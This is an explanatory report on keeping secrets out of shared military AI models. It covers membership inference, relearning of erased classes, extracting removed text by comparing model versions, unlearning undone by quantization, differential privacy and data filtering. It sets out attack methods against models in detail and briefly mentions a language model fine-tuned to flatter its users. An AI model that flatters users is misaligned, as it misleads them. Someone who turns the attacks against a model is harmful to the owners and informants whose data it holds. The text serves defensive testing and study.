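The slides for another talk titled *AI Friendly Hacker* (Héliou, Thouvenot and colleagues, 2024) describe what the team tried. The model was a ResNet50, a common image network about the size of A's classifier. The data came from a public collection of 10,200 photographs of aircraft from 70 families. From May to September, teams could submit two answers a month for each task, and a leaderboard showed their scores.

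| Task | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1: training images | Call every correctly classified image a training image | 56% |
| 1: training images | Likelihood-ratio test | 61% |
| 1: training images | Self-influence, calculated from the weights | 64% |
| 1: training images | Both combined | 65% |
| 2: removed families | Inspect the model's internal features | 70% |
| 2: removed families | Inspect them, then retrain the model on the missing families | 100% |

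The naive method labels an image as training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. The model classified 96 per cent of its training images correctly and 84 per cent of the others, so the method is right about 96 per cent of the training images and 16 per cent of the rest. Each group made up half of the test, so the method scores only 56 per cent overall, but 10 of the 39 submissions scored lower.

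The Thales team's first attempt with shadow models did no better. It scored 66 per cent on a shadow model held back for testing, but 56 per cent on the export model, because the shadow models resembled one another more than they resembled the target. The team then trained new ones without altering the pictures, and varied the training method, step size and number of passes in the hope that some would resemble the target more closely. The likelihood-ratio test then reached 61 per cent. A knows how it trained its own model, so it would not have this trouble, and its test should be somewhat stronger than an attack by B.

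Self-influence, a method that needs the weights, estimates how strongly one image affects the model's output on others of the same family. An image from the training set tends to have more effect. Adding this method raised the team's result from 61 to 65 per cent, a small gain for having the whole file. Jebreel and Sánchez likewise report that weight access adds little to membership inference. If A were worried only about membership, withholding the weights would help less than shortening the model's answers, because the test needs the model's confidence and C will get only the name of the most likely type.

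A score of 65 per cent means 1,040 correct answers out of 1,600, where random guessing would have given about 800. The published results are average accuracies, so they don't show whether any of those answers was certain. The contest also couldn't have measured a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, because a single mistake among 800 unused images is a rate of 0.125 per cent. An owner worried about one hangar photograph therefore learns rather little from the first task.

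### Why the removed aircraft were easier to find

On the second task, the Thales team trained some shadow models on 40 families of aircraft and others on all 70. It first compared how the export model and the shadow models arranged images of each family internally, which gave the 70 per cent. Then it resumed training on the export model to add the missing families, and did the same with shadow models that had never seen them. The team expected a model to relearn a family from its original training faster, and in a different way, than it would learn a new one. This method sorted every family correctly.

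One reason for the difference is that a family leaves far more evidence than a single photograph does. The public collection has about 146 images per family. If each gave an independent hint that was right only 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among them would be right about 99 per cent of the time. Real hints from similar pictures are not independent, so combining them helps less than this, but it still helps. The attacker also doesn't need the owner's photographs, because any pictures of the right aircraft will do, and pictures of most military aircraft are on the internet.

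The other reason is how a network learns. Training a model to separate two similar fighters builds up internal features, such as a response to a certain shape of air intake, that are spread across many weights. Removing the fighters from the list of answers, or even training the model not to recognise them, can leave many of these features in place. Retraining the model to recognise the fighters is then fast because it reuses those features, and the speed reveals that they were still there.

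For A, this is the more worrying of the two results, because the second task recovered the same sort of information as A's ten sensitive types. If A made its 60-type version by erasing those ten types from the present model, B could look for them in the same way. The best attack involves retraining the model, which requires access to the weights, so C could not use it with query access alone. A model trained from scratch on the 60 types would have no erased types to recover.

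The case has limits. Entrants knew which public collection the training images came from, though A's partners would not, and they chose from a given set of families. The contest used only one model, which was small by current standards. Ten teams entered the first task and three entered the second, so one team's perfect score is better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it works. The slides don't name the erasing method, and a better one might have withstood the attack. All the detail comes from the winner, which sells protection for AI models.

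Thales has also overstated the result. Addad and colleagues cite the contest as a case in which the company's team reconstructed confidential training data. According to the team's own slides, it sorted images it had already been given and named families of aircraft, and neither task produced a picture. CAID supports the fear that an enemy with a captured drone could learn which aircraft A can recognise. Nothing in it shows that the enemy could recover A's photographs, as an official might conclude from the word "reconstructed".

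Microsoft ran a comparable membership inference contest from November 2022 to January 2023 and gave entrants the weights, the design and the training settings. A should give its own testers the same information, because a partner may learn the settings from documentation, joint work or an engineer who discloses them.

### Language models and their training text

A language model can leak in a way that an image classifier can't, because its output and its training data are both text. Say A also wants to give B a 7-billion-weight language model that it has fine-tuned on 10,000 intelligence reports. The most direct test is to give the model the opening of a report and see whether it continues it word for word.

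Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, did this under controlled conditions. They trained models on web text cut into sequences of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), after removing every duplicate. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every sequence from its first 32 tokens. The share they could complete fell as the training sets grew, and levelled off at almost exactly the rate for text the models had never seen, so the remaining successes were good guesses. Because a model can complete a stock phrase or a sum without having stored it, A needs to compare the rate for its training reports with the rate for similar reports that it kept out of training, and count only the difference as leakage.

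The same researchers measured how much a model can store. They trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so that any improvement in predicting them had to come from memory. If H(X) is the number of bits needed to write down the data, and H(X | model) the number still needed by somebody who has the model, then

memorised bits = H(X) − H(X | model)

This number rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits barely changed it. But the figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and a different family of models, and found about 0.8 bits per weight.

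Either estimate helps rule out exaggerated claims about how much a model can memorize. If 3.6 bits per weight held for A's aircraft classifier, which is a different kind of network, the kilobyte of weights it has for each training image could store only about 115 bytes about that image. The language model's 7 billion weights, however, could hold about 3 gigabytes at the higher estimate and 0.7 at the lower, while 10,000 reports of 3,000 characters each take up only 0.03 gigabytes. General training has already filled much of that space, but fine-tuning can overwrite some of it, so limited capacity will not protect the reports.

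A's engineers might object that membership inference hardly works on large language models, and for general training they are largely right. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues explain that a model trained on far more text than it can store has to keep shared patterns and drop the particulars. They tested a simple loss-based attack on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack scored 0.96 when the training set had 19 million examples and 0.55 when it had 171 million. Modern models train on 100 or more tokens per weight, and at that ratio the fitted curve predicts that the attack would do no better than guessing on an average example.

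Fine-tuning on secret reports is different. At 700 tokens a report, A's 10,000 reports come to 7 million tokens, or one token for every thousand weights. The model probably goes over them several times at the end of training, so no later training dilutes them. The curve came from models trained from scratch, so it can't give an exact score here, but it provides no reassurance for a set this small. The image results of Jebreel and Sánchez are somewhat reassuring, because their fine-tuned models leaked least of all. Those models made only five or ten passes over tens of thousands of pictures, with strong precautions against overfitting. How A fine-tunes evidently matters as much as whether it does, and only a test on the finished model can show how much it leaks.

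The test should include membership inference as well as word-for-word recovery, because an attacker can use a model to confirm that A has a report even if the model never reproduces the text. In some experiments on web text, the membership attack scored 0.97 on models from which nobody could recover a single sequence.

### Comparing a model with its public original

Most owners of a military language model will start from one that anybody can download. B can then download it too, and compare.

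*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding a substitute for a model's fine-tuning data by comparing its weights before and after fine-tuning. The method uses gradients to search a large collection of public text for the documents that best match the change in weights, but does not recover the original data. The researchers tested the substitute by training a new model on it. In sorting news articles by topic, a model trained on randomly chosen documents reached 65 per cent accuracy, one trained on the substitute 80 per cent and one trained on suitable data 88 per cent. For a model fine-tuned on web documents, the substitute lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, against 2.0 for the expert model. The method closed about two thirds of the gap in the first case and three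 quarters in the second. It may do worse on intelligence reports, which have no close match on the public web, but a partner that wants the model's ability more than the secrets in its training data might be content with a substitute.

A simpler comparison reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. At a middle layer they subtracted one model's activations h, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer, from the other's:

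δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

They then averaged the result over all the texts. The average indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, even though none of the texts had anything to do with it. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the average translated into words such as "Culinary". When the researchers added the average back while the model was answering ordinary requests, the answers drifted towards the training material.

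The researchers tested this on 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion weights, and had an AI agent based on GPT-5 guess what each had been trained for. With the activation differences and five questions to the models, the agent got the broad purpose right in 91 per cent of cases, and with the differences alone it did so in 82 per cent. An agent that could only ask questions, up to 50 of them, got it right in 39 per cent. The agent with the differences and five questions got the fine detail right in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for the agent that could only ask questions. This is the clearest evidence so far that weight access reveals things that query access does not. B wouldn't need the exact version A started from, because the attack worked about as well when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the raw model from an earlier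 stage of its development.

The traces were strong because the fine-tuning was narrow. Broad training to hold conversations left little or no trace. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the fine-tuning data made the agent fail, though one of the three models tested then learned the intended material less well. A model fine-tuned on reports about one class of submarine would be about as narrow as those in the experiment. A can check in an afternoon whether the traces reveal the word "submarine", and it should also check for anything more specific, such as a place name.

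An attacker may soon need less skill for all this. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated an MIT study in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the weights of small networks printed as text, but used Claude Opus 5.5 instead. In 14 of 20 attempts, Claude correctly named the Atari game a network played, working from about 14,000 weights and without running the network. It was poor at identifying training data. Asked what language three text models had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one had trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. Astra had answered that question correctly in all six attempts in the original study, on different networks. But Claude identified the model fine-tuned to flatter its users in all six attempts, a task Astra had failed when given only the weights. Those models had 100 million trainable weights each. Kundu's ten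 experiments cost $83 in total. Results this uneven don't yet threaten A's classifier, but A should include this kind of attack in its tests and repeat it when better models come out.

### What a passed test is worth

For the 60-type classifier, A's testers would begin with the records that could do the most harm, such as the hangar photograph, and run the likelihood-ratio test on each. A random sample would be mostly runway pictures, so its results would look reassuring. The testers would then resume training on the ten sensitive types and compare how quickly the model learns them with how quickly shadow models that had never seen them do. If A used unlearning to prepare the release, they would also test the images that were not removed. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, warn that removing some data can expose the data that remains.

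The infrared sensor needs a different test, because the secret is a fact about the training set as a whole. Inferring such a fact from a model is called property inference. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier, trained on computers' activity logs, that revealed whether the machines had received certain security updates. A could train one group of shadow models with infrared images and another without, then see which group the release version resembles. It should resemble the second, since A plans to leave those images out. The test is still worth running because it catches mistakes, such as an engineer starting from the weights of the old 70-type model to save time.

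A successful attack shows that this version of the model leaks, and A should not release it. If every attack fails, the result holds only for those attacks and those records, and its strength depends on how many records A tested. For example, if A tests 20 sensitive photographs and the attack finds none, it could still succeed on up to 14 per cent of such photographs, at 95 per cent confidence. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, A needs several thousand similar images that it did not use in training. Addad and colleagues advise leaving the most sensitive and unusual records out of training, which protects a photograph that could get somebody killed better than any test.

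A pass also goes out of date as attacks improve. When Carlini and colleagues compared attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models, the best earlier method found 2.2 per cent of training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and theirs found 8.4 per cent. At the stricter rate of 0.001 per cent, the figures were 0.1 and 2.2 per cent. An owner who tested with the best method of 2020 would have measured between a twentieth and a quarter of the leakage an attacker could get from the same weights two years later. A's decision record should therefore list the attacks its testers ran, the date, the access they had, the number of records and the false-alarm rate, so that whoever has to renew the release can see which newer attacks are missing.

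## Preparing a version for release

A has decided what its 60-type classifier may reveal and now has to prepare a version for release. The surest way to keep a secret out of the weights is to leave it out of the training data. If sensitive data has to be included, differential privacy can limit how much any one record changes the model. Unlearning, which is meant to remove information from a trained model, is the least reliable option.

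### Leaving data out

A training image can reveal more than the aircraft in it. The file may carry metadata such as the time, coordinates and camera settings. This is easy to delete, and a classifier that reads only pixels never learns it. The pixels are harder to clean. They can include a strip of text with the coordinates, a recognisable mountain range, or noise and blur peculiar to one sensor. A can crop out the text, mask the background and resize every picture to the same resolution, but each step reduces accuracy somewhat. Masking hides the ground equipment that helps identify a parked aircraft, and resizing removes detail that distinguishes similar fighters.

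Addad and colleagues put this cleaning first because it reduces the need for heavier techniques that hurt performance more. It can also improve the model by catching false or contradictory labels. They want the supplier to record where every image came from and what was done to it, which would let it prove that it trained a defence model only on authorised data. Without such a record, A could not be sure of finding all 4,000 infrared images.

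Cleaning cannot make those images safe, because the secret is that A has them at all. A has to remove them and the pictures of the ten sensitive types, then train again from random or published weights. One training run takes about 17 minutes on a single processor. The release version will do worse at night, and A can measure how much worse on the infrared images it held back. For its language model, A can return to the public original and fine-tune it on fewer reports, with each pass taking under an hour on the same processor. Retraining is expensive only if the secret went into a large model's general training, which can occupy thousands of processors for weeks.

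Thales has worked out how an owner could keep domestic and export versions going side by side. The scheme of Addad and colleagues has eight steps, some of them optional:

1. The supplier trains a first model on data it owns or may use.
2. The country of origin lets the supplier add operational data, but nothing highly sensitive.
3. The supplier retrains the model, which now performs as well as the two can make it together.
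4. The country of origin trains its own copy further, on data it will not show even to the supplier.
5. The country of origin approves a subset of its data for a separate export version.
6. The buyer works with the supplier to retrain the export version on the buyer's data.
7. The buyer trains its copy further in private.
8. The buyer lets the supplier put some of its data into the domestic version.

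The most secret data enters only at step 4, and the weights from that step are not exported. This protects the data only if the export version starts from the first model or is trained from scratch. If an engineer instead fine-tuned the step 4 weights on the approved subset, the export version would still carry the secrets, and the company warns that attacks can expose training data even after a model has been fine-tuned on new data. At step 8, once A's domestic model has been trained on B's images, A probably needs B's consent before it gives C anything made from that model.

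Having two versions in circulation creates another risk, which Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, demonstrated on language models. They fine-tuned a model on a set of passages, then went back to the original and fine-tuned it again without a tenth of them. The second model had never seen the removed passages, so it could not leak them by itself. But an attacker with both models can look at where their predictions differ. If p_old and p_new are the probabilities the two models give to the next token, the attacker picks a token that scores highly on

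log q = log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new)

With w above 1, the formula exaggerates the influence of information that is in the older model but not in the newer one. The attacker also rules out tokens to which the older model assigns a very low probability, which keeps the text coherent. The researchers gave the attack the first half of each removed passage and counted how often it completed the rest exactly. On one benchmark, the older version of the Phi-1.5 model completed 10.1 per cent of passages by itself, and the two versions together completed 22.4 per cent. For the larger Llama2-7B, the figure rose from 38.4 to 43.8 per cent.

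A's domestic version never leaves the country, so the danger arises when A withdraws something after a release. Suppose B has had the language model for a year when A learns that one informant is in danger, retrains without that informant's reports and sends B an update. If B kept the old copy, the difference between the two points to the informant. A should decide what to leave out before the first release. If it has to remove something later, it should change plenty of other data in the same update, which ought to make the comparison less revealing. The attack also works with saved probabilities instead of the old weights, which is another reason to give C only the name of the most likely type.

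### What a gap reveals

B can find out what the classifier is missing by testing it on pictures of aircraft and noting its errors. If it identifies every fighter in a rival's air force except one, either A has no pictures of that fighter or A is hiding something. The first explanation is not credible for a fighter that flies at air shows.

A can make the gap less informative by leaving out more types. If it drops 20 ordinary types along with the ten sensitive ones, someone who guesses that a missing type is sensitive will be right only one time in three, but B loses a third of the types it was meant to get. B would lose less if A chose the types by a rule with an innocent explanation, such as including the aircraft B is likely to meet in its own region, though this fails if the sensitive types fly there too.

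A could also train the release version on magazine pictures of the ten types, so that it recognises them about as well as anybody's model would. A ruled this out when it decided to hide the ability altogether. It should probably reconsider for any aircraft that hobbyists often photograph, because a model that can't recognise such an aircraft at all may reveal more than one that recognises it with mediocre accuracy.

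Gaps are also dangerous to B. A classifier with 60 answers must give one of them, so when shown a type it wasn't trained on, it may label a fighter as an airliner with high confidence. A should add an "unknown aircraft" answer and train it on assorted types from outside its list of 70. Using the ten sensitive types for this training would put information about them back into the weights. A must also tell B that the coverage is incomplete, which the decision record allows because the gaps affect safe use.

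### Differential privacy

A can leave out the records it knows to be dangerous, but it may miss some, because any of the ordinary pictures could turn out to have come from somebody who needs protection. Differential privacy covers every record in the training set, and its guarantee holds even against attacks not yet invented.

Let D be a training set and D′ the same set without one of its records. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the images, so the same data can produce many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

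P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. If ε (epsilon) is close to 0, the record makes almost no difference to which model comes out. The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases in which the first limit fails. Owners usually set it far below one divided by the number of records.

The standard way to achieve this changes the ordinary training step in two places. The computer works out the gradient gᵢ for each record separately and, if it is longer than a limit C, shrinks it to length C. This is called clipping, and it stops any single record from pushing the weights far. The computer then adds random noise to the sum before it takes the step:

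w ← w − (η / n) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise of standard deviation σC ]

Here n is the number of records in the batch, and σ sets the amount of noise relative to the most that one record can contribute. The noise hides the effect of a single photograph, but when thousands of photographs push the weights in the same direction, their combined effect exceeds the noise, so the model can still learn what they have in common. Each step leaks a little information, and software adds up the leakage over the whole run to give the final ε.

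The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. A membership test is a rule that answers "yes" for some models and "no" for others. Let S be the set of models for which the test says yes to the hangar photograph. If A trained on the photograph, the probability of a yes is the test's true-positive rate. If A did not, it is the false-positive rate. Substituting both into the definition gives

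true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Most training records a test can find at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

Suppose the foreign air force has 1,000 hangar photographs, of which 20 reached A. At ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, its test would on average correctly flag at most about half a leaked photograph and wrongly flag about ten others, which would not help it find the photographer. At ε = 8, the formula's limit on the share of leaked photographs the test can find is 2,981 per cent, and the exchanged version of the definition lowers that only to 99.97 per cent. An attack on such a model might still fail, but the guarantee no longer rules out success.

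The guarantee covers one record at a time. For a group of k records the exponent grows to kε, so at ε = 1 and 1 per cent false alarms, the limit on detecting a group of five related photographs is e⁵ (148) times 1 per cent, which is over 100 per cent and therefore no limit at all. The guarantee gives no useful protection to the 4,000 infrared images as a group. To protect them at a total ε of 1, A would have to train with an ε of 0.00025 per image, and the noise would make the model too inaccurate to be worth releasing. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn what many records share, so it does not hide the existence of an infrared sensor that produced thousands of them.

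A can get some group protection by redefining a record as everything that came from one source. If an informant supplied 30 photographs, the computer clips their combined gradient instead of clipping each photograph's gradient separately. The guarantee then covers the informant, but the model learns less from the photographs.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test of this trade-off, in which Google trained a language model with a billion weights from the start with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorised text, even when they accepted near matches, while every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some.

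| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion weights, ordinary training) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights, from 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The Google team says VaultGemma performs at roughly the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap between it and Gemma 3 may come from its older design and training recipe rather than from differential privacy. VaultGemma also makes more things up than Gemma 3, which would matter more to an intelligence analyst than a lower test score. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that 39.5 per cent of what VaultGemma wrote on science topics was factually correct, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3.

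The guarantee also covers only individual records, which in VaultGemma are sequences of 1,024 tokens. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record, so a document that appeared seven times has an effective ε of up to 14.

A would probably lose more accuracy than Google did. Google averaged the noise in VaultGemma's training over batches of about 518,000 sequences, which is five times as many examples as A has images. The same noise would disturb training far more if it were averaged over a few thousand images. Clipping also does the most harm to unusual pictures, because they have the longest gradients, and the model may need those pictures to learn to recognize rare aircraft. A can reduce the damage by starting from weights trained on public photographs and adding noise only while it trains on its own images. Sinha and colleagues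 warn that this leaves the data from the first stage unprotected, but that does not matter if all of that data is already public.

### Unlearning

Unlearning would start from A's finished 70-type model and change its weights until it behaves as if it had never seen the ten sensitive types. It is popular because it can take a tiny fraction of the computing that retraining a large model would need. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, experimented with three main approaches for language models:

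- Gradient difference runs training backwards on the unwanted material. It minimises L_keep − L_forget, so the loss rises on what the model should forget and stays low on the rest.
- Entropy maximisation trains the model to give every possible answer the same probability when the unwanted subject comes up.
- Representation misdirection works on the model's activations. It pushes them in a random direction for unwanted material and holds them close to their old values for everything else.

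All of these can stop a model from giving the right answer without removing the knowledge behind it. The French contest showed that this knowledge often remains.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, examined how common this is in image classifiers. They used ten unlearning methods to remove a class from a small network, then tried to restore it without using any images. Their attack feeds random activations to the network's last layer. It keeps the activations that the layer confidently assigns to a remaining class, relabels the least certain activations as the missing class, and retrains only that layer. On CIFAR-10, the DELETE method had cut accuracy on the removed class to zero. The attack raised it to 95 per cent, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 95 to 91 per cent.

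The same attack on a network that had never seen the class raised its accuracy on that class from zero to 33 per cent. Features learned from other pictures are evidently enough to recognise some images of a new class, so only recovery beyond that level suggests that the unlearning left some knowledge of the class behind. By this standard, two of the ten methods held up well on CIFAR-10.

A method's success on one set of pictures is weak evidence that it will work on A's. The researchers also tried an earlier attack that uses five real pictures of the missing class, which any air force could find. On CIFAR-10, a method called SCRUB kept this attack to 1 per cent accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, the attack reached 59 per cent against SCRUB and between 37 and 86 per cent against the ten methods, compared with 4 per cent for a network that had never seen the class. In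 A's favour, the attack without pictures became unreliable when the researchers removed several classes at once. It failed completely against DELETE with five classes removed and had limited success with ten.

Language models recover just as readily. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an attacker some of the removed facts and fine-tuned the model on them. The model then regained 88 per cent of its original accuracy on other removed facts, which nobody could guess from the first group. The attacker may not even need relevant data, since Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, restored almost all of the lost performance by training on unrelated data. They also raised accuracy more than tenfold in some cases just by rephrasing the question or putting five examples in front of it, which C could do with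 query access. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes the cause of this weakness as poorly understood.

B might even undo the unlearning by accident when it compresses the model, as is often done for the small computers on drones. A common way to compress a model is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, which rose to 83 per cent after quantization to 4 bits.

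The explanation is simple arithmetic. With N bits, the permitted values are a distance Δ apart, where

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, quantizing to 4 bits gives a spacing Δ of 0.1 between representable values. A weight that unlearning moved from 0.312 to 0.318 then rounds to 0.3, as it would have before unlearning, so the change is lost. At 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625, and the two values round to different numbers. Unlearning methods deliberately keep changes this small because larger ones would damage the rest of the model. Learning rates in common unlearning benchmarks are 10⁻⁵ or less, compared with about 10⁻⁴ in ordinary training.

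Two papers report unlearning that survives compression. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method whose effects survived rounding to 8 and 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding made the models somewhat worse in general. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports similar success after changing only about 0.1 per cent of the weights. Compression is a much easier test than deliberate retraining by an engineer, so neither result would justify giving B an unlearned classifier.

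### Making the removal last

An experiment by Lee and colleagues explains why a model's behaviour is poor evidence that it has forgotten something. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. The bilingual model had kept its knowledge of Korean in its weights, and training a new model on the outputs did not transfer that knowledge.

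This suggests a remedy. The owner first unlearns the secret, then trains a fresh model on the outputs of the unlearned one (a process called distillation). Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

w_damaged = (1 − α) · w_unlearned + α · β · noise

The second number, β, sets the strength of the noise and matters less than α. At α = 0 the weights are unchanged, and less of them remains as α approaches 1. More damage makes the removal last longer but takes more distillation to repair. At its strongest, the method produced a model of 100 million weights that resisted retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing, and the researchers had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data. On Gemma-2-2B, which is about twenty times larger, the method lowered the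 score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 per cent and did no better than rival methods overall. The researchers suspect they distilled the larger model for too short a time.

There is stronger evidence for filtering the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In another, for the last stage of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens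 of the missing material, whereas attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions if someone gave them the relevant text. For a weapons expert this is a serious weakness, but it matters less to A, because a partner that can supply the secret report already has it.

Filtering depends on good labels. A knows which sensor took each picture, but a photograph labelled as an airliner may have a sensitive fighter parked behind it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method designed for mistakes like this. The owner adds spare neurons to the network and trains it so that the secret material mainly changes those neurons, then deletes them and briefly retrains the rest to repair the damage. In one test, the researchers removed what a small model had learned from children's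 stories about forests and trees. The method beat filtering when they had labelled only some of the stories. The network seems to store what it learns from related unlabelled material in the spare neurons too. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the network, and Oregon, Texas and Sacramento ended up there as well.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version that sorts the training data into three groups. Material labelled secret can change only the reserved weights. When the model trains on material labelled safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so it learns to work without them. All other material trains the whole network as usual. After training, the owner sets the reserved weights to zero.

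The researchers tested the method on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, treating biology as the knowledge to protect. In each block of the network, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts of a language model that relate words to each other) and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. An attacker who retrained the model on biology needed 350 steps to restore the subject, compared with only 50 for a model that had unlearned it by representation misdirection. When biology articles were filtered out of the training data instead, the attacker needed 325 steps, or 350 if medicine, chemistry and environmental science were also filtered out. The method slowed training by 5 or 6 per cent.

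A second test measured how much unlabelled material leaked into the rest of the network. The researchers trained the model on 144 million tokens of Spanish that were not labelled as secret. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

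This could suit an owner with several partners, because one training run produces both a full version and a reduced one. Modular models that serve several clearances at once use the same idea. But the experiments measured only how much ability a model had lost. They did not test whether someone could still confirm that a single photograph was in the training set. The full network also processes the unlabelled data, so the reserved weights can influence the others during training. For a classifier that A can retrain in 17 minutes, leaving the data out requires fewer resources and is easier to defend to an auditor.

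### The versions for B and C

A should train B's version from public image weights, using cleaned pictures of the 60 ordinary types. If the types are evenly represented, about 82,000 pictures remain after A drops the infrared images and the ten sensitive types. A should also drop any photographs as dangerous as the one from the hangar. A should itself compress the model for the drones and test the compressed file, because that is the version an enemy would find in a drone's wreckage.

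Differential privacy is probably not worth the lost accuracy here. A has cleared B to see the ordinary pictures, so the remaining danger is that an enemy captures a drone and uses its model to find out whether A has a particular photograph. If A can list the few hundred pictures for which that would matter, leaving them out of training reduces accuracy less than adding noise to everything. If it cannot, perhaps because informants supplied thousands of them, A should train with an ε of 1 or 2, treat all the pictures from each informant as one record, and check whether the model is still accurate enough to use on the drone.

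C should query the same version on A's servers. If C queried the 70-type model while software hid the ten sensitive names, the model's accuracy on infrared pictures would still expose the sensor, and one mistake in the software would expose the names. Although C is not cleared for even the ordinary pictures, it does not need a version with stronger protection, because the short answers it gets already hamper membership tests. A second version would also give B and C two models to compare.

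If B and C receive the same version, an imitation that C trains on the model's answers would also imitate the classifier on B's drones. Someone could use the imitation to look for disguises that fool the drones. Giving C a separate model would not reliably prevent this because, as Addad and colleagues point out, a picture altered to fool one model often fools others too.

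## Training with partners without exchanging data

A trained the release version only on its own pictures. B has photographed aircraft in its own region, and adding those pictures would probably improve the classifier for both countries. But B may refuse to send them because it, too, has sensors and sources to protect. Two arrangements let allies learn from each other's data without exchanging it. In federated learning, each country trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the weights. In the other, a partner sends its training code to the country that holds the data and gets back a trained model.

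### Sending updates instead of pictures

*Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways for allies to build a common model. The US Army Research Laboratory and the British defence ministry paid for the research. In the data-sharing mode, partners send their training data to whichever of them has enough computing power. In the model-sharing mode, each partner trains on its own data and a server merges the resulting models. The paper recommends model sharing when the datasets are too large to send, or when they would reveal details of the equipment that collected them. The second reason applies to A's infrared sensor. Both reasons are the researchers' arguments about what a coalition would want, made four years before the trial on Salisbury Plain.

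In the usual form of federated learning, the server sends every country the current weights w. Each country k trains for a while on its own nₖ pictures and returns its update uₖ, the amount by which each weight changed. The server then averages the updates in proportion to the number of pictures:

w_new = w + Σ (nₖ / n) · uₖ

Here n is the total number of pictures. If A trains on the 82,000 pictures used to train the release version and B trains on 20,500 of its own, A's update counts for 80 per cent and B's for 20 per cent. The countries repeat this for many rounds.

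Whether this saves bandwidth depends on the model. B's 20,500 pictures would take up about 3 gigabytes uncompressed, and 30 updates of 102 megabytes each total about the same. A and B's reason to use federated learning is therefore secrecy. A country with years of drone video would also save bandwidth.

Verma and colleagues also derive a rule for when a partner's data is worth having. If Q is the number of training examples and ν the share that are wrong, a country gains when

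Q_combined · (1 − ν_combined) > Q_own · (1 − ν_own)

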